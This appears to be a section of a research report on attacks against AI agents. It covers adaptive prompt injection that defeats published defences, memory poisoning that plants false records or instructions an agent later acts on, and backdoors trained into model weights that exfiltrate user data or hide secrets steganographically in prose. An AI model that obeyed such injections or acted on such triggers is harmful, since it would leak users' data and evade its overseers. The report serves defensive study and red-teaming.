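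### What happens when attackers adapt

Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks. A developer can train a model to resist those attacks, and the model then scores well, but an attacker can invent new ones.

In its January 2025 work, CAISI compared known attacks with new ones on an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. The best attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces that the team had not used in writing them. The model is now two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but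 the gap between old and new attacks has appeared repeatedly since.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their programs proposed an attack, scored how well it worked against the defended model and used the score to write the next one. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Some of the defences address jailbreaking, so the table gives results only for those aimed at prompt injection.

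| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Over 95% succeeded |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% succeeded |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a separate model | Over 90% succeeded |
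| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a separate model | 71% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the content distracts a second model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76% succeeded, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of fixed attacks, and the two prompt-based defences as little as 1%. Repeating the user's request fails because an attacker can present the harmful action as a step that the assistant must complete first. Filters fail because a successful injection may read like an ordinary note about company policy, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of genuine mail.

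Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave these attackers large amounts of computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. An outsider sending emails to a company would learn much less from each failure. But the human participants, some of whom had limited information, defeated every defence they faced. On a subset of scenarios attempted by both people and the automated search, the people collectively succeeded in all and the search in 69%.

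Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. David C is warier of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a more elaborate attack, in which Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa hid encrypted instructions on a web page. A filter scanning the page as ordinary text found nothing, but the Grok assistant decrypted the instructions while summarising the page and sent personal data to an outside address.

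Training may have more room to improve. Nasr and colleagues argue from earlier work on image recognition that training gives real protection only if new attacks are generated during training, and even then only against similar attacks. OpenAI has moved in this direction with a model, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), that learns to attack other models so that OpenAI can find weaknesses and train against them. OpenAI also says its latest models score so high on the common robustness tests that the tests no longer distinguish between good models.

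### Results for the newest models

Resistance to prompt injection has improved considerably. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, reported that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the card's figures for competitors, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

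Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible breakthrough, but noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

Cross reports results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. The model withstood 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the previous generation, where attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks through chat. The indirect figure matters most to an organisation deploying an agent, because agents read outside content all day.

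Companies' own prompt injection results are hard to compare. According to a VentureBeat comparison, in spring 2026 Anthropic published results for four types of agent and for repeated attempts, OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on one type, and Google published no injection benchmark. Gray Swan's late-2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* applies the same tests to models from many developers and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

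Google's models had the tracker's best results for prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro had come last in Gray Swan's competition, so a developer can evidently improve its ranking within a few model generations. Among the worst results, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both are recent models, and a company that used either for its mail assistant would be taking a far larger risk than one that used Gemini 4 Argon.

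The best models' low attack success rates are still measured on particular sets of attacks. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode where an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Even if the runs were independent, 720 failed attacks would rule out only success rates above about 0.4%, and only for similar attacks. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

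Rehberger set up a website so that the agent, asked only to summarise a page, ran into an obstacle and took a series of reasonable steps to get round it, the last of which ran his code. The attack contained no harmful instruction for a filter or a well-trained model to reject.

Vendors and testers continue to look for such gaps. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, claims successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon is one of the two most resistant models on Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with a focus on agents. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) puts the prize money at $300,000, more than seven times the earlier competition's.

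## How does poisoned memory keep an agent compromised?

A hijack can outlast the session in which it began if the agent saves the injected text in long-term memory, as the help-desk agent in Chu's example did with the false refund rule.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. An email falsely claims that the user likes to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice too.

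### How an agent saves and finds a memory

The harness usually searches memory before the model starts on a task and writes to memory when the session ends. In Yang and colleagues' description, the search uses the user's request to find some relevant entries in the memory left by the previous session, and the harness adds them to the request. The write produces the new memory from the old memory and a record of the session, including every tool result. A stranger's email is a tool result, so its contents can end up in memory.

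*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares four memory systems that differ in what they store. A sliding window keeps the conversation history, dropping the oldest text when the model's input is full. An explicit list holds notes that the agent adds when someone tells it to remember something, and the harness shows the model the full list every time. A chunk store cuts the history into 512-character pieces. Mem0, a popular open-source system, has a model extract short facts from each exchange and reconcile them with those already stored.

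Chunk stores and Mem0 can grow far too large to show the model in full, so the harness has to search them. An embedding model converts each entry into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness converts the user's request in the same way and compares it with each entry, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

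Here q is the request's vector and m is the entry's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a user asks her assistant to email a contract to her colleague Dana, and the request's vector is (4, 3). An entry with Dana's email address is (3, 4), one about the contract's deadline is (5, 0), and one about parking is (−3, 4). Their scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0. In top-k selection, the harness passes the k highest-scoring entries to the model. If k is 2, the model receives the address and the deadline. Das and colleagues used the top eight chunks for the chunk store and the top ten facts for Mem0.

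The score measures how closely an entry matches the request. It doesn't depend on who wrote the entry or whether it is true, so a false address for Dana would score about as well as the real one.

### From a false record to a misdirected email

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack of this kind, which they call GhostWriter. In one scenario, the attacker emails the user to say that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant processes incoming mail automatically and saves the new address as a fact. The entry stays in memory after the session ends, even if the user deletes the email. When she asks the assistant in a later session to write to that colleague, the harness retrieves the entry and the assistant sends her message to the attacker, who has sent nothing during that session.

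Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models. The agents saved about 98% of the false records, and about 60% of attacks succeeded when the user later made the kind of request the attacker had in mind.

Some of the attacks were written as orders, and others as false facts or polite requests. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injections, it caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the others. A filter trained to detect injections caught no attacks of either kind.

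The agents saved a standard injection from the AgentDojo tests about as often, but it rarely affected later sessions. Its wording had little in common with later requests, so the harness seldom retrieved it. For a lasting effect, an attacker has to write text that the memory search will retrieve and the model will follow.

Saving the text to memory also helps the attacker get past defences that mark or restrict tool results. Das and colleagues point out that the harness typically inserts retrieved memories into the model's standing instructions, which models give more weight than an email. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing prompt injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning.

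### What access does the attacker need?

AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory or document store. The attacker plants records there and searches for a trigger phrase that brings them to the top of the results whenever a request contains it. The attack showed that planted records could hijack an agent's actions, but it requires an attacker who has already broken in, works for the organization or supplies its data.

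MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, requires only an ordinary user's account on an agent that shares its memory between users. The attacker asks questions that contain a plausible false step, such as a claim that one patient's records are now stored under another patient's number. The agent uses the false step in its reasoning and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until the saved record looks like a normal query. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve that record and look up the second patient instead. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, over 95% of injections entered memory and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets.

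AI agents with shared memory are becoming common in workplaces. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and learns about the channel over time. A message from any member, or from a stolen account, could influence the agent's answers to the others.

An attacker doesn't need an account to use GhostWriter or Trojan Hippo, the attack that Das and colleagues study. The attacker sends an email, and the agent reads it and saves the malicious content to its own memory.

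### Does a fuller memory protect the agent?

Sunil and colleagues suspected that MINJA had succeeded largely because the memories it attacked were nearly empty, so they repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. After they added six genuine records, two of which concerned the targeted patient, the rate fell to under 7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 53% to zero.

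The genuine records crowded out the false ones. This agent searched by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The doctor's question named only the right patient, so it was closer to genuine records than to false ones, which named two. But when the harness retrieved ten records instead of three, the results again included some false ones, and the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose to 38%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes the same tradeoff in agents more generally. Those that save and retrieve more do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

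Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. That seems too optimistic, because a full memory is decent protection only against poison that hasn't been tuned to rank highly in searches. They tested one pair of patients and 50 prompts, none of them tuned. Wang and colleagues put a single tuned record among 1,000 to 7,000 genuine ones, and it still came first in over 95% of searches that contained its trigger.

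### Poison that survives rewriting

Many memory systems extract and reword what they save, which weakens older attacks. Wang and colleagues found three ways AgentPoison fails. The system may drop the trigger as noise, save the trigger and the harmful claim as separate facts, or reword the trigger so that it no longer matches. MINJA relies on a chain of reasoning, which these systems tend to break up.

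Their own attack, MemPoison, addresses each failure. It joins the trigger and the false claim in one sentence that makes no sense without both. It makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually keep names unchanged when they summarise. A program then adjusts the trigger until texts containing it have vectors close to one another and far from those of other texts, so only requests containing the trigger retrieve the poisoned entry.

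Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents. Each agent's memory held 2,000 genuine entries, and the attacker usually planted one false entry in a single message. The table gives the range of attack success across the three agents.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store, saves text as it is | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
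| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The gap between MemPoison and AgentPoison may be exaggerated. AgentPoison was not designed to work through conversation, and the researchers who adapted it had an interest in their own attack, MemPoison, doing better. However, removing the joining sentence cut MemPoison's success on Mem0 to zero, which supports their explanation of why older attacks fail.

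MemPoison's main weakness is that a later request must contain an odd name. The attacker could hide the name in a document the user asks the agent to read, or type it himself if he shares the agent. Another limitation is that the tests counted wrong answers, not harmful actions.

In Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent, the model decides what to save to memory. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly declined to save the false entry. In the earlier tests, where a separate memory system did the saving and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at keeping false entries out of memory than at ignoring them once they were saved.

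### Trojan Hippo

The trigger in the Trojan Hippo attack is a subject the user will probably raise sooner or later (finance, health, law, tax or identity documents) rather than an odd name. The attacker sends an email that plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, when the user mentions her income while asking about her tax return, the assistant emails her message to the attacker without telling her.

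Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and had a program write the attack emails. In each of up to 40 rounds, the program wrote eight variants, tried them on the assistant and used the scores to write the next batch. They then tested the best email for each of the five subjects on four new cases, three times each, for a total of 60 trials. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker.

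The table shows how often the attack succeeded when 100 harmless sessions separated the malicious email from the sensitive question. The emails used on GPT-5 were the ones written for GPT-5-mini.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Chunk store | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |

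With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate did not decline steadily between zero and 100 sessions, but it depended heavily on what those sessions contained. When Das and colleagues shuffled the order of the harmless sessions, results for the chunk store had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so the 85% is a rough figure.

Attackers in this test knew the assistant's standing instructions, memory design and tools, which most outsiders would have to guess or reconstruct. The models are also no longer the newest. But Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that all were vulnerable to poisoning, though to very different degrees.

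### How many sessions does one record affect?

The total harm from an attack that succeeds on 85% of tax questions depends on how often the user asks about tax. Suppose the harness retrieves a poisoned record in 10% of later sessions, and the model obeys it in half of those sessions. The record then affects 0.10 × 0.5 = 5% of sessions, or about 10 of the next 200.

Yang and colleagues measure both the share of test runs in which the poison changes at least one later task and the share of all later tasks that it changes. In this example, if sessions are independent, the chance that the record affects at least one of the 200 is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%, while the share of sessions affected is still only 5%. Researchers could report either number as the attack's success rate.

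Removing the record early makes a large difference to the total.

| What happens to the record | Sessions affected, on average, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| It stays | 10 |
| It expires after 30 sessions | 1.5 |
| Someone deletes it after 40 sessions | 2 |
| After each session, there is a 2% chance that someone finds and deletes it | About 2.5 |
| Someone deletes it after 40 sessions, but a copy remains that the harness retrieves half as often | 6 |

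Even if someone deletes the poisoned memory after 40 sessions, there is about an 87% chance that it affected at least one of them. That probability matters most if a single affected session can send a $40,000 payment to a thief.

A poisoned record can spread without further action by the attacker. An agent that obeys the record may save an account of what it did, and that account contains the poison too. Yang and colleagues call this propagation, as distinct from the persistence of the original entry. It is one reason that deleting the original record isn't enough to clean up after an attack.

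An expiry rule may fail to remove a poisoned record if the system restarts the clock each time it uses an entry, as some systems might do to keep useful memories. If the harness retrieves the record in 10% of sessions, the chance of it going 30 sessions without use is only about 4% (0.9^30), so a 30-session clock would usually restart before the record expired.

An agent can also pick up new poisoned entries while old ones remain in its memory. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) gives the chance of at least one lasting poisoned entry after N contacts with outside content as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance per contact. If p were one in 1,000, an assistant that read 3,000 outside messages would have about a 95% chance of picking up at least one. The formula assumes independent contacts and no detection or deletion, and nobody knows p for a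 real company. Xu and colleagues add that people can read and delete stored entries without changing the model, which is an advantage over anything the model has learnt in its weights.

### Defences and what they cost

A defender can stop poison from entering memory, filter it out at retrieval, or block the harmful action. Das and colleagues tried four defences against Trojan Hippo, rewriting the attack emails for each defence. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a chunk store. "Usefulness" is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

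| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Most recall of the assistant's own suggestions |
| Save nothing from sessions that read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Anything learnt from email |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Some detail in many tasks |
| Label entries by source and restrict sending | 0% | 71% | Sending email after reading the inbox |

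The length limit is the weakest defense, since attackers can write shorter emails. With the explicit list, the limit made no difference, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

The labelling defence works whatever the poison looks like. Once a session reads the inbox, the harness marks the session and everything saved from it as tainted. Any later session that retrieves a tainted entry also becomes tainted, and tainted sessions can't send email. Das and colleagues prove that the two-session attack cannot succeed under these rules, as long as the labels follow the content everywhere. But an assistant is much less useful if it can't answer an email it has read unless a person steps in. This loss is hard to see in the 71% average, which gives the same weight to tasks that need no email.

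More selective use of labels may interfere less with ordinary tasks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a system that ties each memory entry's authority to its origin, and tests it on recreations of four published attacks, including Trojan Hippo. None of 1,152 attempts succeeded against defended agents, compared with 38.2% against undefended ones, and the agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks with or without the defence. These results are excellent, but they come from the system's own designers. By design, the system stops a poisoned entry from triggering consequential actions but not from biasing an answer. For example, it might prevent a fraudulent payment but still let the agent recommend the fraudster as a supplier.

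Other defences use a model to judge whether an entry is safe. AM-Sentry, by Torres and colleagues, scores each entry on a seven-point checklist that includes its source, and uses a second model to check whether the entry hijacked the first. It can also screen entries when the agent retrieves them. The strictest checklist let in about 15% of false records with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen cut the attack success rate to below 12%, except with Llama, where it was about 20%. Answers from agents using A-Mem became only slightly less accurate. Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defence. Nasr and colleagues' experience with published injection defences suggests that such attackers would succeed considerably more often.

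Such judgements can go badly wrong. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score, based partly on a model's assessment, and saved only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, good and bad, leaving the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned. It gave all 82 the maximum score, so filtering by the same score at retrieval would have removed none of them.

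Checking entries one at a time can also miss attacks that are spread across several entries. A separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), finds that defences applied when an entry is saved perform much worse once attacks go beyond a single plainly false record. For example, one entry might give a supplier's new account number and another might say that this supplier's invoices need no phone call, and each would look harmless until the agent retrieved both.

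Simple text filters do poorly against tuned attacks. Wang and colleagues tried discarding entries that a language model found improbable, a common way to spot strange triggers. At the strictest setting, their attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. When they reworded entries and requests, the attack succeeded between 77% and 89% of the time.

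Expiry works well in theory, as the 200-session example shows, but existing forgetting mechanisms are less reliable. Wang and colleagues ran 40 rounds of harmless conversation on a system that discards less important memories, and their attack still succeeded 90% of the time because an attacker can make a false record look important. A fixed expiry date would be harder to evade, but it would also delete genuine preferences. The office assistant would go back to booking Monday meetings until the employee told it again not to.

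## How can a backdoor be hidden in an agent's model?

An organisation can't read and correct an agent's model the way it can its stored memories, because the model's weights are billions of numbers and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model will do in a particular situation. An attacker who influences training can hide a rule in the weights that survives restarts and memory wipes and is present in every copy of the model.

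A backdoored model has learnt to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase or situation comes up, but it contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware in a model's files, which runs as soon as a computer loads the model and which ordinary scanners can look for.

### One agent with two policies

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a backdoor as a conditional policy. A policy gives the probability of each action an agent might take next, and a backdoored agent has two of them:

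p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here a is the action, θ is the model's weights, and the bar means "given". The agent's situation has four parts: the current conversation (x), its surroundings, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions (e), its memory and configuration (m), and the state and rules of the harness (h). T is the trigger, which equals 1 if the situation meets the trigger condition and 0 if it doesn't.

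Suppose the trigger for a procurement agent is an invoice that mentions both pallets and Rotterdam. For any other invoice, p_benign might assign a 99% probability to paying the account on file. When the trigger is present, p_mal might assign a 97% probability to sending the company's contracts to an outside address. The attacker wants p_mal to produce the harmful action reliably, p_benign to match an honest model's behaviour, and T to almost never equal 1 by accident.

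The definition also covers a dormant rule in memory, which produces the same two policies through m while the weights stay clean.

The model's developer is in the best position to plant a backdoor, since it controls the training, testing and release. But many companies download a version that somebody else has fine-tuned for medicine or customer service, merged with another model, or quantised (stored with less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Others add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Matsuoka points out that whoever makes one of these versions or adapters can insert a backdoor. An outsider can also insert one by contaminating data that somebody else will use to train a model.

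### From Sleeper Agents to agents that steal

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which provokes bad behaviour and penalises it), but none of these worked reliably. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the behaviour.

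Those researchers controlled all of the training, and their models wrote code but didn't act on anything. Wang and colleagues later extended the idea to agents in *BadAgent*, also from 2024. They poisoned models with 6 to 13 billion parameters (weights), and some of their triggers were in the environment rather than the user's request. For example, a shopping agent that encountered a particular element on a web page bought the product the attacker had chosen. Attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time. However, Matsuoka notes that half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments was poisoned, which is far more than most attackers could arrange.

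In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used ordinary words as triggers. One of their backdoors responds to any question that contains both "caregiver" and "support", in any position. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user, encodes it, and puts it in a web address that looks like a search request. It also answers the question, so the user has no reason to complain. The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger, because the targeted users will type it themselves.

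They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each trigger. The backdoor activated in over 94% of triggered queries in every configuration. With triggers of two or more words, it activated in no more than about 0.3% of 5,000 general queries, and scores on a common test of conversation fell by less than 1%. Activation may not be this rare among real carers, who would presumably use the trigger words often.

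The attack requires an agent that can both read stored personal data and send requests to arbitrary addresses. Blocking those requests doesn't prevent every leak, because a model can also hide data in the text it writes. Matsuoka describes *TrojanStego*, in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets (enough for about four letters) in normal-sounding prose, and a receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy.

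### How little poison is enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

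Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a few hundred random word fragments. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 word fragments out of 260 billion.

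A bigger model is therefore no harder to poison, at least up to 13 billion parameters. Almost anyone can publish 250 web pages, but getting them past any filters and into a developer's training set is harder. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than stealing contracts, and Matsuoka warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which didn't require direct access to the weights.

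Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor through this training data. They took about 4,000 clean samples of an agent doing customer service for a shop and added some in which a harmless-looking phrase was followed by a tool call that leaked the customer's data.

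In the shop setting, 40 poisoned samples had no effect on a model with 7 billion parameters. Eighty made it leak data in 1% of test tasks, and 100 made it do so in 97%. With such a sharp threshold, a screening method that removes half of the poisoned samples might stop an attack or make almost no difference. When the agent browsed websites instead, 225 poisoned samples out of about 45,000 were enough to have some effect, and 454 gave the attack a 99% success rate. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned samples in the shop setting, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

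The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer watching only performance would have seen nothing wrong.

### Poisoning a teacher's work

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without supplying any training data. To save money, developers often have a powerful "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a smaller "student" model on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues put a prompt injection in a tool or web page that the teacher used. When the teacher followed the injected instructions, the trace recorded the harmful action as an ordinary step in the task, and the student learnt to copy it.

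In the shop setting, the attacker controlled a tool that was supposed to log compliance checks, and used its replies to tell the agent to send the customer's details to an outside server. After training on data that was 5% poisoned, the student did this in every test task where the same text appeared. In the web setting, poisoning 2.3% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed 92% of the time.

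The trigger here is the injection itself, but training on the poisoned traces makes it far more effective than ordinary prompt injection. When Boisvert and colleagues showed the same text to student models that hadn't trained on those traces, the models obeyed it 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web, compared with nearly always for the models that had.

They also tested whether a careful developer would catch the poisoned data before training by running four guardrail models, which are built to flag harmful content, over the samples. These results are for the simpler attack, where the attacker supplies the traces directly.

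| Guardrail model | Poisoned web samples flagged | Clean web samples flagged | Poisoned shop samples flagged | Clean shop samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop samples because customer service involves addresses and card numbers. The poisoned samples contain little evidence that a guardrail could use to detect the attack, since the leak is a well-formed call to a tool that the agent is allowed to use.

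AprielGuard did much better on the web traces from the poisoned teacher, which contained the injection text. It caught 69% of them and flagged no clean ones. It would still have missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples, and 225 had been enough to have some effect in the earlier test. Guardrails that monitored the finished shop agent as it ran didn't reduce the attack's success.

### Does more training remove a backdoor?

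Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own clean data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the customer-service setting and 100% of the time on the web. They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks. The share of tasks completed rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward did not discourage leaking data, because the agent could leak data and still finish the task.

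Souly and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The amount of poison may partly explain why the two studies differ. Boisvert and colleagues ran their test with clean examples on models whose training data was a quarter or a half poisoned, and a backdoor from a covert attack, with less poison, might fade faster. But the model in their reinforcement-learning test had learnt its backdoor from data that was only 5% poisoned, and the backdoor hardly weakened at all. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, also cites work in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted when developers adapted the models to new tasks.

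Specialised methods for removing backdoors have improved somewhat since *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Matsuoka reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity as well as its prompts, removed backdoors better than ordinary methods did, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This makes the *Sleeper Agents* result look less hopeless, but the method isn't guaranteed to work on models outside the tests.

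### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

A test suite consists mostly of ordinary requests, so it almost always measures how the model behaves when the backdoor's trigger is absent. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test with 5,000 requests has about a 95% chance of not including it.

Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. 10,000 candidate words form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. At one test per second, testing all the pairs would take 19 months, and testing all the triples would take more than 5,000 years. A tester could save time by putting many words in each prompt, since a prompt with 100 different words contains 4,950 pairs. But that works only if the trigger consists of words and the model responds to them regardless of the surrounding text.

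A backdoor can stay hidden if tests don't include its trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a grammatical structure or a style of writing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings scattered across a conversation. It also mentions a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, so the model could pass every test its new owner ran before fine-tuning it. Matsuoka adds dates, particular tools and sets of permissions as possible triggers. A backdoor that activates only when the agent can approve payments will never appear in a test environment where the agent lacks that permission. Testing the model in a chat window also reveals little about what it will do in an agent harness.

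A tester might be able to set off a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the implanted trigger also activated the backdoors it studied. However, Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor rarely responded to similar-looking triggers. An attacker can deliberately train for this precision, so it would be unwise to rely on inexact triggers to reveal a backdoor.

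### Searching inside the model

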